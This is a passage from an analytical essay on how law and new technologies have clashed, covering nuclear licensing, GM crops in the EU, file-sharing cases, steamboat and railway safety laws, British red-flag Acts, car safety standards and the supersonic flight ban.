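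The tighter rules on owners and manufacturers made them pay after an accident, a cost the industry could spread through insurance premiums and car prices, but didn't require anyone to drive more slowly. Crowds of pedestrians using their equal right to the roadway had slowed every car on the street, and the speed governors proposed in Cincinnati would have done the same, but neither restraint survived the 1920s.

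### Did law lead or follow?

Pearl thinks legal scholars overestimate the importance of law in changes such as the shift from horses to cars. Early hostility to cars was intense. In 1904 New Yorkers attacked cars at least 13 times, and farmers near Rochester, Minnesota, ploughed up roads to keep cars off them. Yet Pearl found almost no outright bans, apart from those on Mount Desert Island in Maine and on Nantucket. People switched because cars were faster, did not need rest or grain, and impressed the neighbours. Some took out second mortgages to buy one. Cities did not need to ban horses to get rid of them. Only a few horse-drawn carriages were left in the cities that eventually banned them, which is why Pearl describes the law as a "clean-up crew".

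This explains the sale of cars better than it explains the rules of the street. For example, Pearl argues that teaching children to look both ways reduced child deaths more than regulating cars did, and presents this as a change in behaviour rather than law. But the lesson had organised backing. By the late 1920s the American Automobile Association led the country in classroom safety teaching, and in 1925 a jury of Detroit schoolchildren sentenced a 12-year-old to wash blackboards for a week for jaywalking. Pearl also uses the history to argue against rushing to regulate driverless cars, so she has a reason to emphasise how little law mattered.

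Norton's evidence only partly supports her. Rules against jaywalking did fail until publicity had changed people's habits. But legislatures could have kept city traffic close to the speed of a horse by requiring speed governors on cars, and the industry spent heavily to prevent that. Law followed public demand for cars, but lawmakers still had to choose who would yield to whom.

Shill (2020) argues in *Should Law Subsidize Driving?* that the law still favours drivers. He defines a subsidy broadly, as anything that makes an activity cheaper than it would be under other rules, with or without a government payment. His examples include weak enforcement of speed limits, zoning that keeps homes far from shops, rules requiring developers to provide parking, and tax deductions that encourage large suburban houses. Planetizen (2019) adds insurance laws that limit what injured pedestrians can collect.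 People without cars help to pay for these benefits, for instance when grocery prices include the cost of parking.

Shill estimates that cars kill nearly 100,000 Americans a year, 40,000 in crashes and 58,300 through pollution. He puts the cost of the crash deaths at $384 billion, using the government's value of $9.6 million per life. The pollution figure is less certain because it comes from an estimate for 2005.

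The main reply is that most people wanted cars and gained from them. Some historians of Los Angeles and the car industry say that the public simply chose the car, and Cincinnati's voters did reject the speed governor. American factories had built 25 million cars by 1925, before most cities required developers to provide parking, so the rules Shill criticises cannot explain most of the original boom. Shill accepts much of this, saying that car dependence began with a mixture of policy and popular preference, that driving has real benefits, and that a subsidy is justified if it leaves society better off overall.

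But people can want cars and also want others to bear part of the cost, and driving is popular partly because these rules keep its price down. Once homes and shops are far apart, even people who would rather walk may have to buy a car. Shill does not estimate how much less Americans would drive if drivers paid the full cost, so he makes a better case that the subsidy exists than that it is large.

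## When did the technology give way instead?

Most histories of law and technology cover railways, aircraft, radio and cars because these technologies succeeded. Machines that lawmakers stopped early usually get little attention. We can therefore use these four cases to study how the law gives way, but not to estimate how often it does.

Suppose 100 technologies conflicted with the law and the law gave way to 30 of them. If historians remember nine in ten of the winners but only one in ten of the losers, they will write about 27 winners and 7 losers. Their readers will conclude that technology wins about 80 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 30 per cent.

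The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that failed arms treaties are famous, but few people have heard of the weapons that states considered and never built. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. In England, investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay or restraint, many of which still need checking.

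Such lists can mislead in the other direction, because they also include technologies that were not good enough. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers who thought petrol cars more masculine and better for touring, but the limited range of the batteries probably mattered more. The useful cases are those where the technology worked, people wanted it, and a legal rule still held it back. File sharing, nuclear power and genetically modified crops all roughly fit, but they too were chosen because of how they ended, so they cannot show how often such rules succeed either.

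### File sharing and Aereo

Napster, created in 1999, let people copy songs from each other's computers. Its servers kept an index of which users were online and which songs they had, and connected their computers to each other, but the music files never passed through those servers. Record companies therefore had to show that Napster was liable for its users' copying.

The record companies that sued Napster faced a difficult precedent. In 1984 the Supreme Court had refused to hold Sony liable for copyright infringement by users of its video recorders, because the machines also had substantial lawful uses, such as recording a programme to watch later. In *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), the Ninth Circuit accepted that nobody should be liable merely for building a system that people can misuse. But Napster knew of particular infringing files, since the industry's trade body had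 told it about more than 12,000, and it could have blocked the users who offered them. It also stood to gain financially, because more music attracted more users. As much as 87 per cent of the files on the service may have been under copyright.

Napster asked the court to order it to pay royalties instead of stopping. Congress had settled the disputes over piano rolls and cable television with a compulsory licence of that kind, but the judges refused, saying that it would give Napster an "easy out". The record companies kept the right to forbid the use of their music and turned down Napster's offer of $1 billion over five years. The service closed in July 2001. Unlike the cable companies, Napster needed agreements with only a few copyright owners, because the companies suing it owned or administered more than 70 per cent of the files on it, so a court had less reason to impose a deal.

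Other companies then tried to operate without the index. Grokster and StreamCast gave away software that passed each search from one user's computer to the next, so the companies did not know who was copying what. People downloaded well over 100 million copies of the programs. Lower courts ruled for the companies, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed them in 2005. Justice Souter wrote that anyone who distributes a product with the aim of promoting its use for infringement is liable for the infringement that results. That aim was easy to prove, because StreamCast had planned to capture Napster's 32 million users if a court shut Napster down, and StreamCast's chief technology officer had said the goal was to "get in trouble with the law and get sued".

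Aereo tried to design a television service that complied with copyright law. It rented each customer a dime-sized antenna in a warehouse, made a separate recording of the chosen programme for that customer, and streamed it to them a few seconds behind the live broadcast. One big antenna would have been simpler, but Aereo wanted to argue that each stream was a private performance to one person. Breyer (2014), writing for six justices in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo, Inc*, rejected that argument because viewers would neither notice nor care about the difference, and because Congress had rewritten the law in 1976 to cover cable companies that did much the same thing. Three justices dissented, comparing Aereo to a copy shop that hands its customers a library card. Aereo then sought the cable companies' compulsory licence, failed to get it, and filed for bankruptcy in November 2014.

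The courts preserved copyright owners' right to refuse permission, but owners could not keep charging what they had for CDs. File sharing continued on networks that no company controlled, even though record companies sued more than 30,000 individuals. Many listeners left file sharing for cheap legal alternatives. Apple opened an online shop in 2003 that sold single songs for 99 cents, and Spotify, which offers a huge licensed catalogue by subscription or with advertising, reached the United States in 2011. American revenue from recorded music fell from $14.6 billion in 1999 to about $7 billion in 2014. By 2024 it had recovered to $17.7 billion, mostly from streaming, but that was still well below the 1999 figure, which is about $27 billion in 2024 money.

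The Supreme Court has since narrowed the rules that the copyright owners relied on. In March 2026 it threw out a $1 billion verdict that music companies had won against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers it knew to be infringing. Knowing about the infringement is no longer enough to make a company liable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). The company must either encourage infringement or offer a service tailored to it. Grokster would still lose under that test. The knowledge-based claim against Napster would be harder to win, but the owners could still claim that Napster profited from copying it could have stopped.

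### Nuclear power in the United States

Before the nuclear industry had built much, it persuaded Congress to weaken an older protection, liability for accidents. Manufacturers and utilities feared that one accident could bankrupt them, and private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 provided up to another $500 million in government money and barred liability above the combined $560 million. A government study that year estimated that a severe accident could cause $7 billion in property damage, more than twelve times the cap.

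Congress amended the Act in 1966 to make operators waive their main defences after a serious accident, so that victims would not have to prove negligence. The Railway Fires Act had similarly made it easier for neighbours to claim, up to a limit. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld the cap. Reactor owners have since replaced the government's share by agreeing to pay into a common fund after an accident, and the total available is now around $16 billion.

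The cap did not make reactors quicker or cheaper to build. Utilities ordered about 40 in 1973, a handful a year from 1975 to 1978, and none for about the next three decades. They finished none of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and 1978.

Opponents had several ways to delay or stop a nuclear plant. Local protests ended a project at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, in 1964. In 1971 a federal appeals court ordered the government to examine each plant's environmental effects more thoroughly, which held up licences for over a year. In 1976 California banned new plants until the federal government had a way to dispose of their waste. Federal law overrides state rules on radiation safety, but in 1983 the Supreme Court let the ban stand because it accepted that California was worried about cost. On Long Island, New York, a utility spent more than $5 billion on the Shoreham plant, but the county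 and state refused to help plan an evacuation, and the plant never operated commercially.

People who blame regulation have strong figures. American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, according to *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by AI Impacts, a research group that works mainly on the future of AI. Regulators changed the rules while plants were under construction, so builders had to redo finished work. South Korea's construction costs are about a quarter of America's. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) concludes from such comparisons that the American increase was a policy choice. But the comparisons do not show which policy was responsible, because France and South Korea also built standard designs, one after another, for state-controlled utilities.

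The Roosevelt Institute's *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse* puts more weight on how Americans built their plants. Each plant was close to a custom design, and workers were idle for up to three-quarters of their scheduled hours because materials had not arrived or too many trades were on site at once. It also mentions that tighter regulation after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident caused rework, so the two explanations overlap.

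Reactor orders collapsed four years before Three Mile Island, so the accident cannot explain the collapse. Slower growth in demand for electricity fits the timing better. Utilities had planned for demand to grow by about 7 per cent a year, which would double it in a decade. After the 1973 oil crisis, growth fell to between 2 and 3 per cent. A utility that had expected to need 10 more gigawatts in ten years now needed fewer than 4, so it might order three reactors instead of ten. Utilities also cancelled many coal plants. Slow growth explains why utilities stopped ordering reactors in 1975, but it explains less well why they did not start again when they needed new plants. By then, reactors had become far more expensive than the alternatives.

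Regulation alone also does not easily explain the trouble with later reactors. AIER (2026), a free-market think tank, credits subsidies in a 2005 law with prompting four new reactor projects. South Carolina's utilities abandoned two in 2017, and the other two, at Vogtle in Georgia, opened in 2023 and 2024. Vogtle's former project director, writing in the Washington Examiner, says they cost $35 billion against a budget of $14 billion and were seven years late. Regulators had approved the design and issued a single licence before the main construction began, a procedure meant to prevent the mid-project changes of the 1970s. The builders were also out of practice, which supports a subtler argument against regulation, that preventing plants in the 1970s stopped the industry from learning to build them cheaply.

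AI Impacts estimates that the United States would have saved $16 billion a year if nuclear plants had supplied an extra 20 per cent of its electricity, or about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, at $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal. Replacing that much coal would also have avoided about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution. If the reactors had replaced natural gas instead, the direct saving would have been close to zero and the avoided deaths about 2,000 a year. The $20 gap also assumes that better rules would have made nuclear power cheap.

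Congress and the president have been loosening the licensing system since 2024. That year's ADVANCE Act told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, to cut fees for new designs and include the benefits of nuclear power in its mission. Congress also extended Price-Anderson to 2065. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide applications within 18 months and reconsider its strict model of radiation risk. In *New Nuclear Responsibility*, Pendleton, Levite and Dalton attribute much of the new interest to technology companies that want electricity for AI, and they point out that delays and cost overruns have ended earlier revivals. Guerra and Khlaaf object in the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) that political pressure will make regulators accept more radiation risk for the public without a clear benefit. Faster licences will not help much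 if Pielke is right that the cost of capital is central. Pielke notes that nuclear plants are expensive to build and cheap to run, while gas plants can be the reverse, so borrowing costs and delays hurt reactors more.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Nobody may sell or plant a genetically modified crop in the European Union without an authorisation, which national governments vote on. Approvals stopped in October 1998. In June 1999 five governments, including France and Italy, announced that they would block new ones until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing the crops. Environmental groups campaigned against the crops, and supermarkets took products off their shelves. Many consumers had lost faith in food regulators after the British government admitted in 1996 that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef.

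The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel ruled in 2006 that the delay had broken trade rules. By then the EU had resumed approvals, starting with a sweetcorn in 2004, but mainly for imports. European farmers can plant only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998, and they grow most of it in Spain. A 2015 law let governments ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, and 17 of them did so across their whole territory. But the EU imports around 30 million tonnes of soya beans and meal a year for animal feed, most of it genetically modified.

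Researchers at the University of Reading estimated in 2011 that European farmers were giving up between €443 million and €929 million a year. The loss was large for the maize growers affected, but it was less than half a per cent of what European farms produce. It was also spread over millions of farmers, and shoppers noticed almost nothing.

Gene editing reopened the question. Older genetic modification usually inserts a gene from another species, but tools such as CRISPR can cut a plant's DNA at a chosen place and make a small change that might have arisen through ordinary breeding. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the old rules covered these plants, although those rules exempted older methods that use radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations. Unlike the judges in the piano-roll case, the EU judges read the statute broadly, so the technology's supporters were the ones who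 needed new legislation.

They got it after eight years, in a regulation adopted on 17 June 2026. The regulation divides gene-edited plants into two categories, according to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could have produced will count as conventional once officials have verified that they qualify. More heavily altered plants will still need risk assessment and authorisation under the existing rules. ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reports that a coalition of 30 farming and food organisations welcomed the change.

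The EU's loosening of its rules on gene-edited plants is limited. Parliament insisted that plants edited to tolerate weedkiller or produce insecticide cannot enter the lighter category, according to its announcement, reprinted in Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. Nearly all the modified crops that farmers grow elsewhere have at least one of these traits. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) lists other gaps, including limits on organic farming and the lack of a similar route for edited animals and microbes. The new rules also apply only two years after they enter into force, so a farmer who wants to plant gene-edited wheat in 2027 still faces the old system.

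### Technologies that people declined

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* has looked for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of the harm it would have done to others. The researchers collect candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature, then work through a standard set of questions about each promising one. They want to predict how attitudes to dangerous AI might affect its development.

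Jeffrey Heninger has completed three studies, on nuclear power, geoengineering, and trials that deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. Geoengineering would cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Most climate scientists oppose research on it, and campaigners have stopped individual experiments. No one ran a trial that deliberately infected volunteers for a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines by slower methods. AI Impacts thinks an earlier trial might have saved more than a month.

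AI Impacts suggests in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* that regulators hold out against such large benefits because the public blames them for approving something harmful but rarely for refusing something useful. That fits both European governments voting on crops and American nuclear regulators. The group also stresses public attitudes, since an executive who built a reactor without a licence would lose far more than the fine.

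The researchers went looking for restraint, so their cases cannot show how common it is. They have studied only three in depth, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists genetically modified crops among the cases they have yet to investigate. The size of the temptation is also uncertain. The index values the nuclear power that countries gave up at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, but the group's estimate for the United States alone is $16 billion a year. The group is most unsure about who would have collected the money. A cooler planet benefits everybody, but nobody can charge for it, so geoengineering may not have tempted any one company or government very much. American utilities mostly stopped ordering reactors because they expected to lose money on them, so their decision is weak evidence of restraint.

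### What the three cases have in common

In all three cases the law already required permission, from a copyright owner, a reactor regulator or a vote of governments, so opponents only had to prevent approval and did not need a new ban. Customers also had an acceptable substitute. People who could not use Napster bought CDs, utilities burned coal and gas, and Europeans ate ordinary maize. Few voters felt a loss large enough to campaign about, even where the total loss was in the billions.

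The cases differ most in how the technology came back. A record company can sell its permission, and once Apple and Spotify offered acceptable terms, music spread online legally within a few years of Napster's defeat. Nobody can buy an exemption from a reactor licence or a crop authorisation, so supporters of those technologies had to wait for legislators to change the rules. In Europe that took 28 years from the start of the moratorium, and most modified crops will still fall outside the new system. In the United States it took 46 years from the last of the old reactor orders, and by then the industry had lost much of its ability to build reactors.

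## Which safety rules written for new machines lasted?

Reactor licences and crop authorisations kept a technology out of use until officials approved it. Most safety rules are milder, letting people use a new machine but specifying how to build or run it. American rules of this kind for steamboats, railway couplings and car design have lasted 60 to 174 years, with many changes. Britain kept its walking-pace speed limits for road vehicles for 31 years before exempting light vehicles. A US rule that stopped cars from starting until people fastened their seat belts lasted 14 months.

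Staying in force is only one part of durability. America's first steamboat law was in force for 14 years but had no measurable effect.

### Steamboats

Boilers on American steamboats often burst. The historian Louis Hunter estimated that explosions killed about 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848. Presidents Jackson and Van Buren both asked Congress to act, and the Senate passed a bill early in 1838. That April, all four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at once near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. The House then passed a bill too.

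The Steamboat Act of 1838 required owners to have the boat inspected every year and its boilers every six months, but it did not define a safe boiler. A federal judge appointed inspectors on request, and the owner paid $5 for each inspection. Mashaw (2008), a legal historian, describes why this worked badly. Judges often lived far from the ports and knew little about the people applying to be inspectors. Hardly anyone understood both hulls and engines. Inspectors competed for fees, and a captain who travelled long distances could pick the most lenient one on the river.

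The Act also made any boiler explosion evidence of negligence in a lawsuit, and a captain or engineer whose carelessness killed someone could be charged with manslaughter. Prosecutors brought 18 cases in ten years and won nine, and six of the nine people convicted had all or part of their penalty cancelled. Congress also made technical mistakes. The Act required crews to open the safety valve at every stop, which could set off an explosion in some conditions. It also required iron rudder chains, which made boats so hard to steer that Congress dropped the requirement in 1843.

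In July 1852 the *Henry Clay*, which had been racing another boat down the Hudson River, caught fire with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats aboard. At least 70 people died. Thirty-three days later Congress passed a much longer Act. It specified the quality and thickness of boiler iron and capped the pressure at 110 pounds per square inch. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure, so that a weak boiler would leak instead of exploding. Engineers and pilots needed licences, which inspectors could take away. Inspectors now received salaries, and nine supervising inspectors met every year to write further rules.

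Some of the owners regulated by the Act wanted it. Owners on the western rivers had asked for government-paid inspectors and for Congress to stop treating every explosion as evidence of negligence, and they got both. Owners on the east coast mostly opposed the Act.

Officials counted 315 deaths on the western rivers in the five years after the Act, against 1,571 in the five years before. The count for the years before came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. If the earlier figure was twice the true number, deaths still fell by about 60 per cent while traffic grew.

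Steamboats were already getting safer before Congress regulated them. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, divided the number of explosions on the western rivers by the distance that passengers and crew travelled, and found a steep fall from the 1820s onwards. The 1838 Act made no detectable difference to that trend, but the 1852 Act did. There were five explosions in 1853, compared with about 22 predicted from the earlier trend. By 1860 the gap had narrowed to six explosions compared with about ten predicted, because explosions would have kept getting rarer even without the Act. Some of the improvement after 1852 may also have come from a new pump. Most explosions happened at or near a dock, where the engine stopped pumping water into the boiler, and a separate pump that solved this problem had come into wide use just before the Act.

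The Act did not cover ferries, tugs or any steamer under 150 tons, according to *Steamboat Inspectors*, an 1853 article in Scientific American. That year an engineer complained in the same magazine, in *The New Steamboat Law*, that the new administration had replaced capable supervising inspectors with men who, it was said, could not stop an engine "to save their lives".

The worst failure came in April 1865, when the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis with more than 2,400 people aboard, most of them Union soldiers released from Confederate prison camps. The 1852 Act's boiler rules were strict enough to prohibit the poor repair made to its boiler, but nobody had enforced them. The boat was also carrying several times as many passengers as it was built for. Most counts put the dead at over 1,700, though the encyclopedia article *Steamboat Act of 1852* gives more than 1,500.

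Congress responded in 1871 with an act that set up a central Steamboat Inspection Service, let inspectors limit passenger numbers, and extended licensing to captains and other officers. The president appointed a supervising inspector-general to run the service, and U.S. Congress' *Title 52 Steam Vessels*, a later compilation of the law, set his salary at $3,500 a year.

Enforcement could still fail. In 1904 the excursion steamer *General Slocum* burned in New York a few weeks after passing an inspection. Many of its life-preservers were rotten, and about 1,000 people died. But Congress kept the inspection system. It had already extended the system in 1897 to larger commercial boats with petrol or electric motors, which the steam laws had not covered. The US Coast Guard carries out the inspections today.

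### Red flags on British roads

Britain's first Locomotive Act, passed in 1861, let steam engines travel at up to 10 miles per hour on open roads. The owners of the road engine in *Powell v Fall* unsuccessfully used this Act as a defence. The 1865 Act cut the speed limit to 4 miles per hour, and to 2 in towns. It also required a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag.

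The typical vehicle was a 12-to-14-ton traction engine, and Members of Parliament had heard about frightened horses and fatal accidents. Railway companies and the horse-drawn carriage trade also lobbied for strict limits on these vehicles, which competed with them.

In 1878 Parliament dropped the red flag requirement and let the person on foot walk 20 yards ahead instead of 60. In 1896 it exempted vehicles under three tons from the walking attendant and allowed them up to 14 miles per hour, which regulators cut to 12. Heavy engines stayed under the older rules. Motorists celebrated the 1896 change by driving from London to Brighton, and Lord Winchelsea is supposed to have torn up a red flag at the start, though national law had not required one for 18 years.

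No car industry existed when the 1865 Act was passed. Karl Benz patented his petrol car in 1886, and French companies began selling cars in small numbers around 1890. The Acts could therefore have held back British makers of petrol cars for five to ten years. They probably did some harm, since few people would buy a car that had to follow a pedestrian. Kyprianou, a law student writing on an Open University blog, overlooks these dates when he repeats the common claim that the 1865 Act was a "crushing blow" to the early car industry, passed because stagecoach and railway companies feared that the car would replace them.

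The case that the Acts did lasting damage to British carmaking is weak. By 1913 British factories were making about 34,000 vehicles a year, fewer than France's 45,000 but more than Germany's, even though the petrol car was invented in Germany and German law never required anyone to walk in front of one. American factories made more than ten times as many as Britain's, but they had a much larger market and Henry Ford's production methods. The Acts may have done more harm to light steam carriages, which British engineers were building by 1860, though nobody can say how good those would have become.

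By the 1890s the rules covered cars, which their drafters had never seen. The law classed a one-ton car as a "locomotive", so it had to travel as slowly as a traction engine. Parliament solved the problem by exempting vehicles below a set weight, and could have done so a few years earlier.

### Couplers and brakes on American railways

In the 1880s, a worker joined two railway cars by standing between them as they came together, guiding an iron link into a socket and dropping a pin through it. Many workers lost fingers or hands, and some were crushed. Brakemen stopped freight trains by running along the roofs and turning a hand wheel on each car.

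Better equipment already existed. In 1887 the Master Car Builders' Association, the railways' own technical body, chose an automatic coupler as its standard. But freight cars travelled over many companies' lines, so a railway gained little from converting its cars until others converted theirs. By 1893 only a minority of cars had the new coupler. Lorenzo Coffin, an Iowa farmer who had seen a worker lose fingers, spent years campaigning for a law. The railway workers' unions and President Benjamin Harrison supported it.

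The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required couplers that locked on impact and that workers could release without going between the cars. It also required each train to have enough cars with power brakes that the driver could control its speed from the engine. Railways had until January 1898 to comply, but the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, extended the deadline to August 1900.

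Federal figures show that coupling accidents killed or injured nearly 11,000 workers in 1892 and just over 2,000 in 1902, while the number of railway workers grew by more than 40 per cent. Railways would have fitted some cars with automatic couplers without a law, but the drop is too large and too close to the deadline for voluntary conversion to explain most of it.

The Act did not specify whether any two automatic couplers had to work together. Four days after the deadline, a brakeman named Johnson had to connect a locomotive to a dining car in Promontory, Utah. Both had automatic couplers, but the two designs would not lock together. He went between them to join them by hand, and his hand was crushed. A federal appeals court ruled that the railway had complied with the Act. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling in *Johnson v. Southern Pacific* (1904), reasoning that Congress had meant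 to stop men from going between cars. When equipment broke the rules, the Act also barred railways from arguing that a worker had assumed the risk, one of the defences that had defeated many injured workers.

Congress extended the Act in 1903 and 1910, and its main requirements are still federal law. The Act described what the equipment had to do rather than naming a brand of coupler, so the railways could improve the design without a new law.

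### Car standards and the seat-belt interlock

American carmakers faced no general federal design standards until 1966. In 1965, the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which blamed the industry for dangerous designs. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise to a Senate committee. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act then passed with no votes against it. Carmakers had opposed federal regulation, but once it looked certain, a single national standard suited them better than a different one in each state. The Act barred states from setting conflicting standards.

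The Act gave a federal agency the power to set safety standards and required manufacturers to tell owners about defects. Early standards covered features such as steering columns that collapse in a crash, stronger door latches and seat belts. Drivers paid for these features in the price of the car and barely had to think about most of them.

It is harder than one might expect to measure what the standards achieved. Langlois and colleagues reprint National Safety Council figures for comparison with steamboats, and these show that car deaths were falling long before 1966:

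| Period | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|
| 1923–27 | 18.2 |
| 1943–47 | 10.5 |
| 1967 | 5.5 |
| 1987 | 2.6 |

The rate roughly halved in the two decades before the first standards and halved again in the two decades after, so the trend alone does not show that the Act worked. Estimates for individual devices are better evidence. The safety agency calculated in 2015 that vehicle safety technologies had saved about 613,000 lives since 1960, more than half of them through seat belts. That total includes lives saved by equipment that carmakers would have fitted anyway.

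Most people did not wear seat belts in the early 1970s, so regulators wanted "passive" protection, such as airbags, that would work without any action by the occupants. Ford's executives lobbied President Nixon against it in 1971, and the industry got a cheaper alternative, the ignition interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until everyone in the front seats had buckled up. Cars built from August 1973 without passive protection had to have the interlock.

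More people did wear their belts. But the sensors could mistake a bag of groceries or a dog for an unbelted passenger, and many owners had the interlock disconnected. Thousands complained to Congress, which in October 1974 banned the government from requiring interlocks. That ban is still law. The interlock, like the speed governor that Cincinnati voters rejected in 1923, interfered with drivers in their own cars.

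In 1974 Congress ended the seat-belt interlock requirement, which annoyed drivers every day, but kept the regulatory system it was issued under. The same law strengthened the 1966 Act by making manufacturers repair safety defects free of charge.

Auto safety regulation weakened in a less visible way. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argue in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that after losing in court and in Congress, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration largely stopped writing ambitious new standards and concentrated on recalls. A recall fixes a defect in one model, but it cannot make every new car safer as a standard can.

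The courts also made existing rules harder to withdraw. The Reagan administration cancelled the requirement for passive protection in 1981, before it had taken effect. Two years later, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had not adequately explained its decision, partly because it had never considered an airbag-only requirement. An agency that drops a rule must therefore give reasons that can hold up in court. Congress, which had ended the interlock by a vote, does not have to give such reasons.

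### Supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound produces shock waves, which people below hear as a crack like thunder, called a sonic boom. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had jets create several sonic booms a day over Oklahoma City for six months. About a quarter of the people surveyed said they could never learn to live with them. *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) traces the 1973 ban on civilian supersonic flight over land to surveys of this kind.

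The FAA's 1973 rule prohibited civil aircraft from exceeding the speed of sound over the United States without special permission. According to the agency's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the aim was to prevent sonic booms, not to limit speed itself. Researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom, and regulators had no reliable way to control one, so they banned the speed that caused it. In 1978 the agency extended the protection to coastal areas by prohibiting aircraft flying to or from American airports from causing booms on shore, even from over the sea.

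Few people had a strong reason to fight the ban. Congress had stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and Concorde, which was British and French, mainly flew across the Atlantic. The ban stayed in force after Concorde retired in 2003. Companies such as Boom Supersonic have since begun developing new supersonic aircraft.

President Trump ordered the FAA in June 2025 to repeal the ban. The order did not end the ban by itself, because an agency has to publish a proposal, take comments and explain its final decision. The order set a deadline of 3 December 2025, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, but the FAA did not publish even a proposal until 2 July 2026. Comments closed on 17 August, and the ban was still in force about a week later, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Bills that would set a legal deadline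 for lifting it had passed the House in March and a Senate committee in July.

The FAA's proposal would replace the speed limit with a limit on the sonic boom's pressure at ground level. It could not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with about 2 for Concorde. Pilots can sometimes meet such a limit by flying high and only slightly faster than sound, because the warmer air lower down bends the shock waves back up before they reach the ground. Operators would have to show the FAA, by measurement, modelling or some other method, that they could stay under the limit.

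If the FAA adopts this rule, people on the ground would keep most of the protection that the 1973 rule gave them. But enforcement would become more complicated, because anyone with radar can check an aircraft's speed, while checking the boom along a whole route requires microphones or a model that the operator may have supplied. The agency has also asked whether 0.11 is the right limit. It chose to set an American limit now because it does not expect an international standard until about 2031.

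### What makes a rule hard to remove

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik follows major American reforms for years after Congress passed them. He argues that passing a law settles less than its supporters think, because public attention moves on while the groups that lost stay organised. Reforms last when they change those groups. Airline deregulation survived after 1978 because airlines rebuilt their routes and businesses around it and Congress abolished the agency that had run the old system. The tax reform of 1986 removed many special exemptions, but the lobbyists who had won them were still there, and Congress soon began adding exemptions again.

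The coupler law fits this argument well. By 1900 railways had converted more than a million cars, and any company that went back to links and pins could no longer exchange cars easily with the others. So nobody had a reason to want the old system back. The steamboat laws had a similar effect on a smaller scale, because licensed pilots had a qualification worth defending. Carmakers, however, could leave out the interlock without redesigning anything else, and drivers and passengers did not know when it had saved their lives.

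Patashnik describes another quick reversal. In 1988 Congress expanded government health insurance for older people and charged many of them extra for it. They protested, and Congress repealed the law the following year. As with the interlock, the people the law was supposed to help also bore its burden, and they noticed it at once.

The argument has limits when applied to machines, because Patashnik mostly studied reforms that took privileges away from organised groups, not technical standards. It is also easy to explain a rule's survival afterwards by pointing to whatever investments people made. A fairer test would be to predict, when rules pass, which ones will last. A prediction made in 1893 would have had to allow for the two extensions the railways later won.

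Britain's speed limits and the American ban on supersonic flight lasted for decades, although hardly anyone had invested in them, because few people wanted to do what they prohibited. Each came under serious attack once someone had a machine worth selling. For the speed limits that was the light car in the 1890s, and for the supersonic ban it was a new generation of jets in the 2010s. A rule that few people have wanted to break may therefore look more secure than it is.

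## What decided whether the old protection or the technology gave way?

Economists, historians and lawyers have proposed several general explanations for results like these. Most fit the railways because they were usually written with railways in mind. A harder test is whether they can explain why two nearly identical cases had different results, such as when a locomotive and a traction engine each burned a farmer's crops.

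### The rival explanations

Gifford's four factors are how often injuries occur, how severe they are, how difficult claims are to prove and how useful the technology is. Judges and legislators are more inclined to make claims harder to win when the technology is useful, and to pay victims without proof of fault when claims are difficult to prove.

As injuries become more frequent and severe, the total loss grows, which gives victims a stronger argument for easier compensation and owners a stronger argument for protection. Suppose a machine injures 100 people a year and the average injury costs 1,000. If the owners must compensate everyone, they owe 100,000 a year. The machine then spreads until it injures 300 people a year, and a heavier model raises the average loss to 2,000, so the owners owe 600,000. If courts instead require proof of negligence and only one victim in four can supply it,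 the owners pay 150,000 and the victims bear the other 450,000.

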